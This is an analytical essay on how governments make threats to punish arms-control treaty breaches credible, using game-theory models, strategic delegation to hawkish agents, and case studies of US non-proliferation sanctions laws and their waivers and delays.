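# Delegating the punishment of treaty breaches to hawkish agencies and legislatures

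## Why would a leader forgive a broken treaty?

Arms control and non-proliferation treaties limit the weapons that states may build, test, keep or pass to others. A breach is an act that violates such an obligation, whether or not anyone has proved it. Parties hope to deter breaches by threatening a response, such as sanctions, new weapons of their own or withdrawal from the treaty. The threat is often weak because, once a breach has happened, the injured government may find that responding would harm it more than ignoring the breach. A rival that expects this can cheat at little risk.

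Governments have tried to make the threat of punishment credible by taking some or all of the choice away from a leader who would rather forgive. Strategic delegation means giving a decision to someone with different preferences, such as a legislature, an agency or a hardline official, so that others expect a different decision. Any agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would raise the same credibility problem, because no court could make either country comply.

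### Treaties without a court

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, bases his account of treaties on the fact that states, unlike firms that sign a contract, cannot rely on a judge to enforce their agreements. A treaty between sovereign states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to comply, given how it expects the others to react if it does not. International bodies are less able to enforce a treaty when the suspect is a great power. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes how the members of the UN Security Council have agreed to act as the court of last resort for the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution against themselves.

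The usual substitute for a court is the threat to respond in kind. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, which two rivals may leave alone because each expects to lose its own if it shoots at the other's. He also worked out when a threat of this sort is enough. In his model a state earns z per unit of time while both sides cooperate. If it cheats it earns a larger amount, a, until the other side notices and reacts, which takes a time Δ. After that both sides stop cooperating for good, and the state loses c per unit of time. If it discounts the future at rate r, it keeps the agreement as long as

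rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

So an agreement is easier to enforce when the parties are patient, when they detect and respond to cheating quickly, when cheating gains them little, and when a breakdown would hurt them a lot. Fearon adds that if the parties expect no available deal to meet the condition, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. A leader who can't believably threaten to punish a breach may therefore never get a treaty.

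Some scholars doubt that treaties need threats. Chayes and Chayes, whose 1995 book *The New Sovereignty* Barrett discusses, held that states comply mostly because compliance is the norm in international law, and that treaties rarely provide for sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered in 1996 that compliance is high because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. Barrett points out that the rarity of sanctions is poor evidence for either side, since nobody has to carry out a threat that everybody believes. In arms control, at least, the norm of compliance has not been enough. Roberts, looking back over four decades, concludes that some states took on commitments intending to cheat.

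### What punishment costs the punisher

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, listed responses to look for when studying past violations. They range from inaction and accommodation through diplomatic pressure, retaliatory breaches and economic sanctions to military action. Almost every response stronger than a diplomatic protest has a downside for the state that makes it. Sanctions cut off trade that both sides wanted. New weapons cost money and encourage the other side to build more too. Leaving the treaty frees the violator from the limits it was still observing, which may be most of them.

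The debate over the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American-Soviet negotiations on nuclear forces, shows that most responses to a violation had serious drawbacks. In the late 1970s the State Department promised that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the possible responses as larger American arms programmes and perhaps the end of the pact. Either would have meant giving up much of what Washington had negotiated for.

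Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a country from violating an agreement only if the country fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered four such consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position that would have existed without a treaty, and measures that go further.

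A year later, in the article that Roberts revisits, Iklé explained why a violator might never face the consequences. The injured government may care more about its long-term policies than about punishing a past breach. People around the world soon forget a violation. Military measures that only restore the old balance are also a weak deterrent, because a violator that expects nothing worse can cheat and, if caught, end up about where it started. Iklé thought a state that wanted to deter violations would have to show it was ready for a "double sacrifice": a heavier defence budget and the risk of a faster arms competition.

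Roberts adds that sanctions usually need several countries to join in, and a breach may threaten only some of them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members showed little in doing the same with Iraq. Allies had also come to distrust American evidence after several disputed accusations, although Roberts suspects that they found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help impose penalties.

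### A breach in numbers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the leader's problem. Only their relative sizes matter. The violator gains 4 from a breach. If the injured state punishes the breach, the violator loses 6 and the injured state loses 3. If the injured state forgives it, the injured state loses 1, for instance because it has to live with a slightly worse military position.

| Outcome | Violator | Injured state |
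| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep the treaty | 0 | 0 |
| Breach, then forgiveness | 4 | −1 |
| Breach, then punishment | 4 − 6 = −2 | −3 |

After the breach, the injured leader loses 3 if he punishes and 1 if he forgives, so he forgives. The violator foresees this and breaches, because it gets 4 from a breach and 0 from keeping the treaty.

The violator would have complied if it had expected punishment, because a punished breach is worth −2 to it and compliance is worth 0. Even uncertain punishment could have deterred it. If the probability of punishment is p, a breach is worth 4 − 6p, which is negative once p is above two-thirds. The leader would gladly have promised to punish with that probability beforehand, and he may have meant it. But by the time he has to decide, the breach has already happened, and punishing won't undo it.

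One objection is that forgiveness invites more cheating, so the injured state loses more than 1 by forgiving. Suppose the violator would follow a forgiven breach with others that lose the injured state a further 4. Forgiving now means losing 5, and a leader deciding alone would punish. Game theorists would ordinarily call the threat to punish credible, because no single player wants to back out of it. But the reason is odd. A reviewer of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) noted that in the standard theory the punisher carries out the threat only because the original cheater would otherwise punish *him*.

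Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, objected that the two sides can renegotiate. In the example, the violator can propose that they skip both the punishment and the further breaches and return to the treaty. That saves the violator 6, and the injured state loses 1 instead of 3. Both are better off, so both should agree, and a violator who foresees this has no reason to fear the punishment.

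A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not jointly agree to cancel it when the time came to carry it out. Farrell and Maskin's formal definition applies to a whole plan of play, including what the players will do after each possible act of cheating. The plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if no player would abandon it alone and if it never has the players follow one path when another path in the same plan would be strictly better for both. (They also define a stronger version, which compares the plan with other weakly renegotiation-proof plans.) The punishment in the example fails because the plan also contains the path of keeping the treaty, and both states prefer going back to that. Fearon's permanent breakdown, which he chose for convenience, fails for the same reason. A more painful breakdown does more to deter cheating, but it also gives both states more reason to call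 it off.

Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) later found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired the proof with slightly stricter conditions in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*. The definition does not depend on that proof.

### From games to treaties

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) applied the idea to treaties on shared natural resources, and his 1998 paper gives a more general version. He requires a treaty's threats to be individually rational, meaning that each country is willing to do its part in a punishment if the others do theirs. The threats must also be collectively rational, meaning that the countries that are supposed to punish don't prefer, as a group, to overlook the offence or settle for something milder. He thinks it would be arbitrary to let diplomats negotiate before a breach but not afterwards,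 since they meet face to face and can reopen a treaty whenever they like.

His model has N identical countries. When z of them cooperate, each cooperator earns −c + dz and each defector earns bz. After a breach, the offender makes amends by cooperating while all the others defect, for as long as it had cheated. Each punisher earns b during that time. If the others forgave the offender, everyone would cooperate and each would earn −c + dN. The punishment therefore survives renegotiation only if b is at least −c + dN, or

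N ≤ (b + c) / d.

If b = d = 3 and c = 4, punishing is worth 3 to each punisher. In a treaty between two countries, forgiving is worth only 2, so punishing is the better choice and the treaty can be sustained. With three countries, forgiving is worth 5, so they would rather forgive and the treaty can't be sustained. Barrett also finds that large groups can sustain full cooperation only where the total gains from it are small, because the more a treaty is worth, the more its members want to restore it after a breach.

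In Barrett's model, a pair of countries can always find a punishment that survives renegotiation, but it may be hard to apply to a treaty between two great powers. The offender has to keep complying while the injured state takes its turn at cheating, and the injured state has to gain from it. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep to its limits while its rival openly builds past them. Where the available punishments are sanctions or an arms race, they hurt the injured state too, as in the example. Barrett also assumes that all countries are alike, and he notes that the model does not suit some problems, including trade agreements.

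### Making forgiveness expensive

If the punishment itself cannot be made to pay, a government can change who decides on it, or what it costs to call it off. Four devices attempt this:

- A mandatory response law requires stated penalties once officials have made a finding, which is the official determination that a breach has occurred.
- A compulsory compliance report obliges the executive to tell the legislature at fixed intervals whether other states are keeping their treaties, as the State Department did when it accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles.
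- A public commitment exposes a leader to an audience cost, the domestic political loss he suffers if he promised to act and then does nothing.
- A hardline official, or hawk, values punishing a breach more than the leader who appoints him, or minds its costs less.

When judging any way of delegating punishment, it helps to ask what the leader would lose by stopping the punishment and what happens if the accusation is false.

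The override cost is the political or legal loss a leader takes to stop a punishment that a device would otherwise impose. In the original example, the leader loses 1 plus the override cost if he forgives and 3 if he punishes. He therefore lets the punishment proceed if the override cost is above 2 and still forgives if it is below 2, however stern the law or speech sounded.

The violator can also offer the leader a concession to stop the punishment. Suppose the override cost is 5. The leader then loses 6 in total if he stops the punishment and 3 if he lets it go ahead, so he will want a concession worth at least 3, perhaps in some other negotiation. Assume that the violator loses as much from the concession as the leader gains. The violator would give up 3 to avoid losing 6, and it would still keep 1 of the 4 it gained by cheating. The override cost must be above 6 before even the smallest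 concession the leader would accept leaves the violator worse off than if it had kept its word. The violator may have to concede more than that minimum. Miller and Watson, who model the negotiation explicitly, find that how well the players can do depends critically on their relative bargaining weights.

A high override cost is much less attractive when the accusation is wrong. A false alarm is evidence or a finding of a breach when the accused state has complied. The accused has gained nothing, but punishment still makes it lose 6 and the accuser lose 3. Suppose the leader discovers the mistake in time. Without a device, he would lose nothing by dropping the matter, so he drops it. With an override cost of 5, he would lose 5 by stopping the punishment and 3 by letting it continue, so he punishes a state he knows is innocent, unless the device lets him correct a false finding at a smaller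 loss.

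## How does handing punishment to a hawk make the threat believable?

A leader who would forgive a breach can hand the decision to someone who wouldn't. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling described two ways an agent can make a threat or demand more believable. The agent may have instructions that are very hard to change, so the other side sees no point in pressing him. American diplomats are in this position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and won't meet again in time to change them. Or the agent may have stakes of his own. A driver settling an accident claim out of court can't threaten to sue as convincingly as his insurance company, because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims.

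The hardest threats to make are those that the threatener would not want to carry out. Schelling suggested handing the whole matter in such cases to an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying out the threat, and who suffers none of the further harm from doing so.

Schelling returned to the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. There, in *A Reorientation of Game Theory*, Schelling (1980) mentions extortionists who employ sadists to collect their money, and governments that conspicuously give authority to a military commander "of known motivation". He also gives a numerical example in which a player who moves second gets 1, because his opponent moves first and can count on how he will respond. If the player irreversibly gives his move to a third person who always prefers the other response, the opponent opens differently and the player gets 5. Even after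 paying the third person 2, he would keep 3.

Military planners have considered the same step with nuclear weapons. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling discusses proposals raised in the 1964 presidential campaign to let American commanders abroad decide on nuclear use. He thought part of the motive was to substitute "military boldness for civilian hesitancy", or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. A legislature can have a similar effect without a formal mandate. Many senators were angry at President Kennedy's restraint over Cuba in 1962, and Schelling suggests that their anger may have helped convince Moscow that his patience had political limits.

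But he doubted that the United States could make extreme threats believable merely by calling them automatic, as Khrushchev did in 1959 when he told the American statesman Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". The Soviets would expect Washington to think again and find a way to give them one more chance.

### A hawk in the example

Suppose the injured leader in the opening example lets an official decide whether to punish. The official shares her country's losses, but she also gains h from punishing, either out of conviction or because her career depends on it. Punishing is worth h − 3 to her and forgiving is worth −1, so she punishes if h is above 2.

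The leader still prefers forgiveness, so as before he will stop the punishment if the override cost is below 2. A hawk he can easily dismiss therefore doesn't make his threat more believable.

She can also only punish a breach she detects. If she punishes every breach she detects, the probability of detection, q, has to be above the same two-thirds that deterrence required before. Appointing a more zealous official, say by raising h from 3 to 30, doesn't change that threshold. A heavier punishment would lower it. If the punishment made the violator lose 12, q would only have to be above one-third.

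When a breach happens despite the threat and the hawk punishes it, the leader loses 3 instead of the 1 he would lose by forgiving it. Some breaches will still happen, because a rival may gain more than 6 from cheating or may misjudge the hawk. If every rival would have cheated against a forgiving leader, and detection is certain, the leader loses less with the hawk only if the hawk deters more than two-thirds of the breaches. If the hawk deters half of them, the leader loses 1.5 on average, which is worse than forgiving every time.

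### How hawkish should the agent be?

Central banks face a similar problem with inflation. A central bank wants firms and workers to expect stable prices, but once they have agreed on wages, it can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Firms and workers foresee this and agree on higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

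Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than the society does. Inflation falls, but after a large supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, the banker lets employment swing more than the public would like. The ideal banker therefore places a large but finite weight on inflation.

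In the treaty example, the counterpart to the oil shock is a crisis in which the injured state needs the violator's help. Suppose that punishing loses the injured state 3 in normal times but 10 in the crisis. An official with h = 5 punishes in normal times and forgives in the crisis, where punishing is worth −5 to her and forgiving −1. An official with h = 10 punishes in both, so the leader loses 10 in the crisis when he could have lost 1. But with the milder hawk, a rival that sees the crisis coming can wait for it and cheat then.

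Rogoff's case for an agent with different preferences carries over to arms control, but a central bank has advantages that a treaty hawk lacks. The bank sets interest rates itself, several times a year, and anyone can judge it by published inflation figures. An official who wants to punish a breach may need money from the legislature and help from allies. Breaches are also rare and often disputed, so she has few chances to build a record that would convince a rival she will punish one.

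### Can the rival see the mandate?

Delegation deters only a rival that knows about it. Schelling calls binding oneself a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand the commitment. In the example, the leader does worst by delegating to a hawk in secret. The rival breaches because it expects forgiveness, and the hawk then punishes it, so the leader loses 3 instead of 1. No leader would choose this, so a rival that has seen no mandate has good reason to assume there isn't one.

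In the model from *Strategic Delegation and Centralised Climate Policy* (2017), a draft paper on markets for emission permits, a government has an incentive to pick an agent with different preferences only because the other government can observe those preferences. The draft defends the assumption that they are observable by noting that high-level political delegates generally have well-known agendas.

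The rival needs to know more than an official's views, because the leader could appoint a famous hawk in public and tell her in private to go easy. The rival knows that he would be tempted to do so after a breach. If it believes with probability v that the hawk is free to act, and the chance of detection is q, it complies only if v times q is above two-thirds. With an 80% chance of detection, v must be above five-sixths. This is a reason to prefer a statute to an official with a reputation, since the rival can read a statute and would hear about an amendment, though it would also read any waiver in the statute.

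### Can the violator buy off the hawk?

The violator may also try to bargain with the agent after the breach. In an example from Schelling's 1956 essay, a man would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet is meant to leave the seller no choice but to accept his price, but she can offer the third party a modest sum to release him and threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet has mainly moved the bargaining to someone else, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or less willing to concede.

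In the treaty example, the hawk gets h − 3 by punishing. If she forgives in return for a concession worth x to her, she gets x − 1, so she accepts any concession worth more than h − 2. Assume again that the violator loses as much from the concession as the hawk gains. The violator would give up as much as 6 to escape punishment, so the two can find a deal whenever h is below 8. The punishment is renegotiation-proof only when h is above 8.

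Deterrence requires somewhat less. The violator gained 4 from the breach, so it loses overall if the smallest concession the hawk would accept is worth more than 4, which happens when h is above 6. An official with h = 7 would settle for a little over 5, leaving the violator with slightly less than −1, which is worse than if it had complied.

An official with h = 3, by contrast, would punish if left alone but would forgive the breach in exchange for a concession worth just over 1. She deters very little if the violator can negotiate with her and bargains well. Even if h is high enough, the violator can still take its offer to the leader, whose override cost must be above 6 for the same reason. The violator will approach whichever of the two would accept the smaller concession.

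One remedy is to make the agent hard to bargain with. Schelling notes that firms no longer have to hear their debtors' pleas once they hand the debts to a collection agency. In his earlier essay, he mentions that rotating policemen, or assigning them in random pairs, limits bribery, and he imagines companies whose whole business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A buyer could also place his bet with several people, so that it becomes too expensive to bring them all into the negotiation. A legislature has some of this last advantage, because a violator would have to satisfy a majority of its members, who may want different things.

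The violator can also argue that its act falls outside the agent's mandate. Schelling discusses negotiators who weaken an opponent's commitment by showing that its key term, such as "productivity" in a wage dispute, has several meanings. A mandate to punish "significant" violations would be open to the same tactic, and a hawk who was willing to punish might then have no authority to do so.

### A hawk who would punish anyone

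So far the hawk has gained h only from punishing a breach, but real hawks may dislike the rival itself as well as its cheating. If an official gains h from punishing the rival whatever it does, and h is above 3, she wants to punish it even when it keeps the treaty, because punishing loses her country 3 and leaving the rival alone loses nothing.

Such an official destroys the incentive to comply. The rival ends up with −6 if it keeps the treaty and −2 if it breaks it, so it may as well take the 4. More generally, let p be the probability of punishment after a breach and f the probability of punishment after compliance. The rival keeps the treaty only if −6f is greater than 4 − 6p, which means

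p − f > 2/3.

Deterrence depends on how much more likely punishment is after a breach than after compliance. A hawk who raises both probabilities by the same amount makes the rival worse off without giving it any new reason to comply. Honest mistakes about who has cheated also raise f, the probability of punishing a rival that complied.

This conflicts with the previous condition. An official with a general taste for punishing the rival leaves a compliant state alone only if h is below 3, but she needs an h above 6 to resist a hard-bargaining violator, so no level of general hostility meets both conditions. Either she must be eager to punish breaches in particular, which is difficult for an outsider to judge, or someone else must find that a breach occurred before she can act. The second arrangement seems safer, but it helps only if the people who make the finding don't share her hostility.

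### When both sides delegate

*The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets* (Arvaniti and Habla, 2020) traces the formal study of strategic delegation to Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987), who studied firms whose owners pay managers partly for sales. Such a manager produces more than one who cares only about profit. If the rival firm knows about the contract, it cuts its own output to keep the price from collapsing, and the first firm's owner gains.

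A simple example illustrates the size of the effect. Two firms sell the same product, and each earns 60 minus their combined output per unit. Each owner chooses his best contract given the other owner's choice.

| Owners who reward sales | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 20 and 20 | 400 and 400 |
| Only the first | 30 and 15 | 450 and 225 |
| Both | 24 and 24 | 288 and 288 |

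Each owner wants to reward sales, but when both do so they earn less than if neither had. When firms with differentiated products compete on price, however, Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that owners distort the contract the other way and give managers less than their marginal profit. An owner wants an aggressive agent against a rival that gives way, but a gentler one against a rival that matches every move, as two states in an arms race may do.

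Arvaniti and Habla find a similar problem in climate negotiations between two countries. Each government appoints a delegate who cares less about climate damage than it does, so that the other country will cut its emissions more. The delegates then bargain over emission permits, and if they fail to agree, each sets policy for their own country. Cooperation still lowers total emissions, but one government may end up worse off than it would be without an agreement. Both governments gain if, for instance, the two countries' costs and damages differ by a factor of no more than 1.2.

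If the governments take back the decision when talks fail, neither can lose by negotiating. This remedy would not suit a treaty hawk, because the leader's power to take back the decision after a breach made his threat weak in the first place.

Delegation can also weaken the treaty. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2020) models identical countries that can join a treaty to cut emissions. Under a modest treaty, members take account of only a fraction of the damage they do to one another. Without delegation, such a treaty can attract more members than a strict one. The effect of delegation depends on who decides whether a country joins.

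Suppose governments decide whether to join a treaty and then choose agents to set emissions. Governments outside the treaty pick agents who care less about the damage than the governments themselves do, which pushes other countries to cut more. Governments inside a modest treaty pick agents who care proportionally more than those they would pick under a strict one. The treaty therefore becomes as demanding as a strict one and loses the members its modest terms were meant to attract. At most two countries stay in, and the governments are worse off than if they had not delegated.

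If the agents also decide whether to join, delegation can produce the best outcome for every government. With 20 countries, the treaty can require members to count only one-nineteenth of the damage they do to one another. The governments then choose agents who care about that damage 19 times as much as they do. The agents find the treaty undemanding, so they all join, and they cut emissions by exactly as much as the governments wanted. Spycher and Winkler admit that with about 200 countries this would resemble a climate change denier handing the decision to an Extinction Rebellion activist.

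These results apply only partly to arms control. The collapse to two members doesn't threaten a treaty that has only two parties. In the model, if both countries join, they reach the outcome that is best for them jointly, whoever decides on membership. More importantly, the managers and climate agents act all the time, and delegation changes what they do even when nobody cheats. A hawk whose only power is to punish breaches has nothing to do while both sides comply, so two such hawks can watch each other without making either state worse off. The trap returns if the hawk also decides how many weapons her own country builds.

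The problem can also return after a breach. Suppose that the violator also has a hawk, who answers any punishment by punishing in return, and that the payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The injured state now loses a total of 9 if it punishes, 3 from punishing and 6 from the retaliation, but only 1 if it forgives. Its official must therefore gain more than 8 from punishing before she will act, where 2 was enough before, so the violator's hawk in effect protects its breach. If the injured state's official punishes anyway, the violator ends up with −5 and the injured state with −9, and each leader has to incur his override cost to stop a further round.

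Schelling describes two bargainers who each mail a binding offer before the other's arrives. This commits them to incompatible positions, and no sale takes place. Governments that independently appoint hawks run the same risk. They can reduce it by agreeing in the treaty which responses to a breach are lawful, so that the violator's hawk has no mandate to retaliate against a lawful response.

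## Can a law force a president to punish a violation?

Since the 1970s Congress has passed a series of laws that require a response to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010) describes what triggers each law's penalties and how long they last. It also describes how far the president can delay or waive them, which mostly determines how tightly the law binds him.

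### How the laws work

The Glenn amendment of 1977 is among the strictest such laws. Its current version, in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, applies when the president finds that a "non-nuclear-weapon state" has exploded a nuclear device. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of that term excludes Russia and China, so a test by either country would not trigger the law.

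The president can't delegate the finding. Once he makes it, he must tell Congress and impose seven penalties "forthwith". The penalties end most aid, arms sales, military financing and government credit. They also require the United States to oppose international loans to the country, stop American banks from lending to its government, and block exports of certain technology.

The president may delay the penalties once, for up to 30 days of a congressional session, if he certifies that imposing them immediately would harm national security. He can waive them only if Congress first passes a joint resolution. This section of the law has no general rule for ending the penalties once they are in place.

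Three other laws distribute the work differently:

| Law | Trigger | What the president must do | Main way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symington amendment, 1976 | Trade in uranium enrichment technology without international safeguards | Find that it happened | Waiver |
| Glenn amendment, 1977 | A nuclear test by a non-nuclear-weapon state, among other acts | Find that it happened and impose penalties at once | Waiver, if Congress first allows it |
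| Pressler amendment, 1985 | No certificate for Pakistan that year | Certify that Pakistan has no nuclear device | Signing the certificate |
| Chemical and biological weapons act, 1991 | A government's use of such weapons | Decide within 60 days and impose penalties at once | Waiver, if essential to national security |

The 1991 act sets out the most detailed procedure for making the finding. Under the U.S. Code, the 60 days begin when the executive branch receives "persuasive information" that a government may well have used chemical or biological weapons, or made substantial preparations to do so. The president must weigh physical evidence, the accounts of victims and witnesses, and whether the accused government would admit United Nations investigators.

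If the president finds that the government used the weapons, five penalties follow. He must also choose at least three of six further penalties unless he certifies within three months that the government has stopped using the weapons, has given reliable assurances for the future, and will allow inspections.

The act lets the president end the sanctions after a year, but only if the offender is also compensating the people it harmed. A wrongly accused government could hardly agree to compensate anyone without seeming to admit guilt.

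Most of these triggers concern dangerous conduct, whether or not it breaches a treaty. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their nuclear tests did not breach it. Another clause that the Congressional Research Service describes comes closer to enforcing treaties, because it bars American arms sales to any country that the president finds in material breach of its binding non-proliferation commitments to the United States.

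### Waivers

A president who needs the violator can waive the punishment, as happened with Pakistan. President Carter found in 1979 that Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant, and the Symington amendment cut off most American aid. According to *Confrontation and Retreat*, Robert Hathaway's account of Congress and the South Asian nuclear tests, aid between 1982 and 1990 was possible only through presidential waivers.

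The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States wanted to supply the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. The Symington amendment allowed a waiver only with reliable assurances that Pakistan would not develop nuclear weapons. Congress removed that obstacle in 1981 by writing a special waiver for Pakistan. The Reagan administration arranged a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package, and Pakistan continued its nuclear programme.

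The Pressler amendment reversed the default by stopping aid unless the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. A president who wanted to ignore Pakistan's nuclear program could no longer just stay silent, because continuing the aid required him to sign a statement that might be false.

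Presidents Reagan and Bush signed the certificate until October 1990, when Bush could not, and most aid ended. By then the evidence about Pakistan's programme had grown stronger, but the last Soviet troops had also left Afghanistan, in February 1989. So the case doesn't settle whether the certificate requirement would have stopped aid while Washington still needed Pakistan.

The most recent large waiver concerns Russia's war in Ukraine, where Congress wanted to punish aggression rather than a breach of arms control. President Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act on 18 September 2026. On 16 October, two days before the act's main deadline, he issued an order that imposed its tariffs but also waived them, along with nearly all of its sanctions. He only had to certify to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest. Alex Raufoglu (2026) reports criticism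 from both parties in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect* and notes that the waivers have no expiry date.

Congress had to include the waiver to get the law. Mondaq's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the White House had opposed earlier versions without a broad waiver. The final votes were 86 to 11 in the Senate and 262 to 159 in the House, according to PortNews' *Trump waives new US Russia sanctions, delaying shadow-fleet vessel review* (2026). The House majority was about 62%, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which suggests why Congress agreed. Congress usually needs the president's signature on a law meant to bind him, and he can ask for a waiver in return.

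Presidents don't always get the flexibility they want. In 1990 Bush blocked a forerunner of the chemical and biological weapons act because he thought its sanctions were too rigid. The next year Congress passed the act, which was very similar and allowed only limited waivers, and Bush signed it.

### Putting off the finding

A president who can't waive the penalties may try to avoid the finding that triggers them. In 1995 the White House asked the Justice Department how long the president could delay such a finding under the part of the 1991 act that punishes foreign companies for helping chemical or biological weapons programmes. The department answered in *Presidential Discretion to Delay Making Determinations Under the Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1995).

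The act requires sanctions "if the President determines" that a company contributed to such a programme. The department's lawyers concluded that he must make this finding once the evidence compels it. They thought the broadest reading, which would leave him free never to determine anything, would defeat the purpose of the law.

The president could delay, because the company provisions set no deadline. But the delay had to be necessary to protect intelligence sources or methods used against the spread of weapons. He could wait, for example, while the same source was gathering information about other suppliers, or while officials looked for evidence they could show in public. He could not delay indefinitely, or for the sake of relations with another country or unrelated intelligence work.

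The lawyers allowed the president to delay a finding if it would endanger the life of an intelligence source and the government had no reasonable way to protect the source. The delay could last as long as the danger did. This was the only exception they made, but in a footnote they left open the possibility of others in circumstances they had not yet been asked about.

The law's text was inconclusive, so the lawyers relied on its history to find permission to delay. The CIA had unsuccessfully asked congressional committees to add protection for its sources. But two congressmen had agreed in a conversation on the House floor that the president could delay in rare cases, and Bush had adopted this reading when he signed the law. The department treated the reading as Congress's view. The opinion set real limits on delay, but the president's own lawyers had drawn them, and no court had tested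 them.

Under the opinion, the president is bound by the 60-day limit when the accused is a government rather than a company, although he also has a broader waiver for governments. The Justice Department thought Congress had left him more discretion overall in dealing with governments, because foreign policy is more directly at stake.

An administration can withhold the finding that triggers a penalty in exchange for a concession, as the United States did in a whaling dispute with Japan. American law required penalties against a country once the commerce secretary certified that its nationals had undermined international whaling limits. After Japanese whalers exceeded their quota in 1984, the secretary agreed not to certify Japan in return for its promise to stop commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), the Supreme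 Court ruled five to four that he had acted lawfully, because Congress had not ordered him to certify every breach of a quota.

This deal was the kind of renegotiation that weakens threats of punishment, and it was made before the penalties could start. It may also have been good for whales. A law forcing the secretary to certify Japan would have prevented the deal, unless Congress was willing to change the law.

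### Missing the deadline

The 1991 act's 60-day deadline should prevent this kind of delay, but the act has no penalty for missing it. On 4 March 2018 attackers used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England, and his daughter. On 15 March the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in blaming Russia. Counting from that day, the deadline fell in mid-May, but the State Department did not make its finding until 6 August.

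The second round of penalties took longer. On 6 November the department told Congress that Russia had not met the three conditions. Trump did not order the further penalties until early August 2019, almost nine months later. These penalties included restrictions on Russian government borrowing from American banks.

The act's drafting helped him, because it gives three months for the certification but sets no deadline for starting the second round. The Biden administration also went past the three months, though by only 11 weeks, after its 2021 finding that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

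The act's most recent target is Sudan. On 24 April 2025 an official using powers delegated by the president found that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons. The department's statement to Congress on 22 May, reproduced in Scoop's *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* (2025), gave 6 June as the approximate start of sanctions. They began on 27 June, nine weeks after the finding, although the act requires the president to impose them "forthwith".

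By then the administration had softened three of the five penalties. The State Department's *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by Sudan* (2025) waived the ban on foreign aid and allowed officials to license some arms exports to buyers other than Sudan's government. It also made exceptions to the restrictions on sensitive technology, including one for passenger aircraft safety parts. The bans on military financing and government credit remained fully in force.

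Sudan's three months to meet the conditions ended in July 2025. The department decided on the second round of sanctions on 23 June 2026 and published it on 20 July, as Baker McKenzie's *Additional Sanctions on Sudan Under the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control* (2026) describes. The United States would oppose international loans to Sudan, ban nearly all exports except food, and exclude airlines owned by the Sudanese government. But the department greatly narrowed the export ban by waiving it for goods outside its list of controlled items.

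Sudan denies the charge. Libby Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, reports that a Sudanese government committee found no evidence at the sites it examined. The American ambassador replied that this did not replace independent verification and called on Sudan to admit international inspectors. Sudan claims it had invited American experts and got no answer. A France 24 investigation published after the first sanctions found strong evidence that the army had used chlorine gas.

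Partial waivers weaken deterrence even when the president does punish. In the opening example, if waivers cut the violator's loss from 6 to 3, the violator still gains 1 overall, even if punishment is certain. Delay also weakens deterrence, as in Fearon's model.

### When Congress forgives

In 1998 President Clinton imposed the penalties the law required, but Congress then undid them. India tested nuclear devices on 11 May, and Clinton imposed the Glenn penalties two days later. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and he imposed them on Pakistan on 30 May.

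Farmers were among the first Americans to object. Pakistan was a large buyer of American wheat, and the ban on government credit threatened those sales. On 9 July the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt agricultural credit. The exemption and relief for medicines and fertiliser became law on 14 July, about two months after the first penalties.

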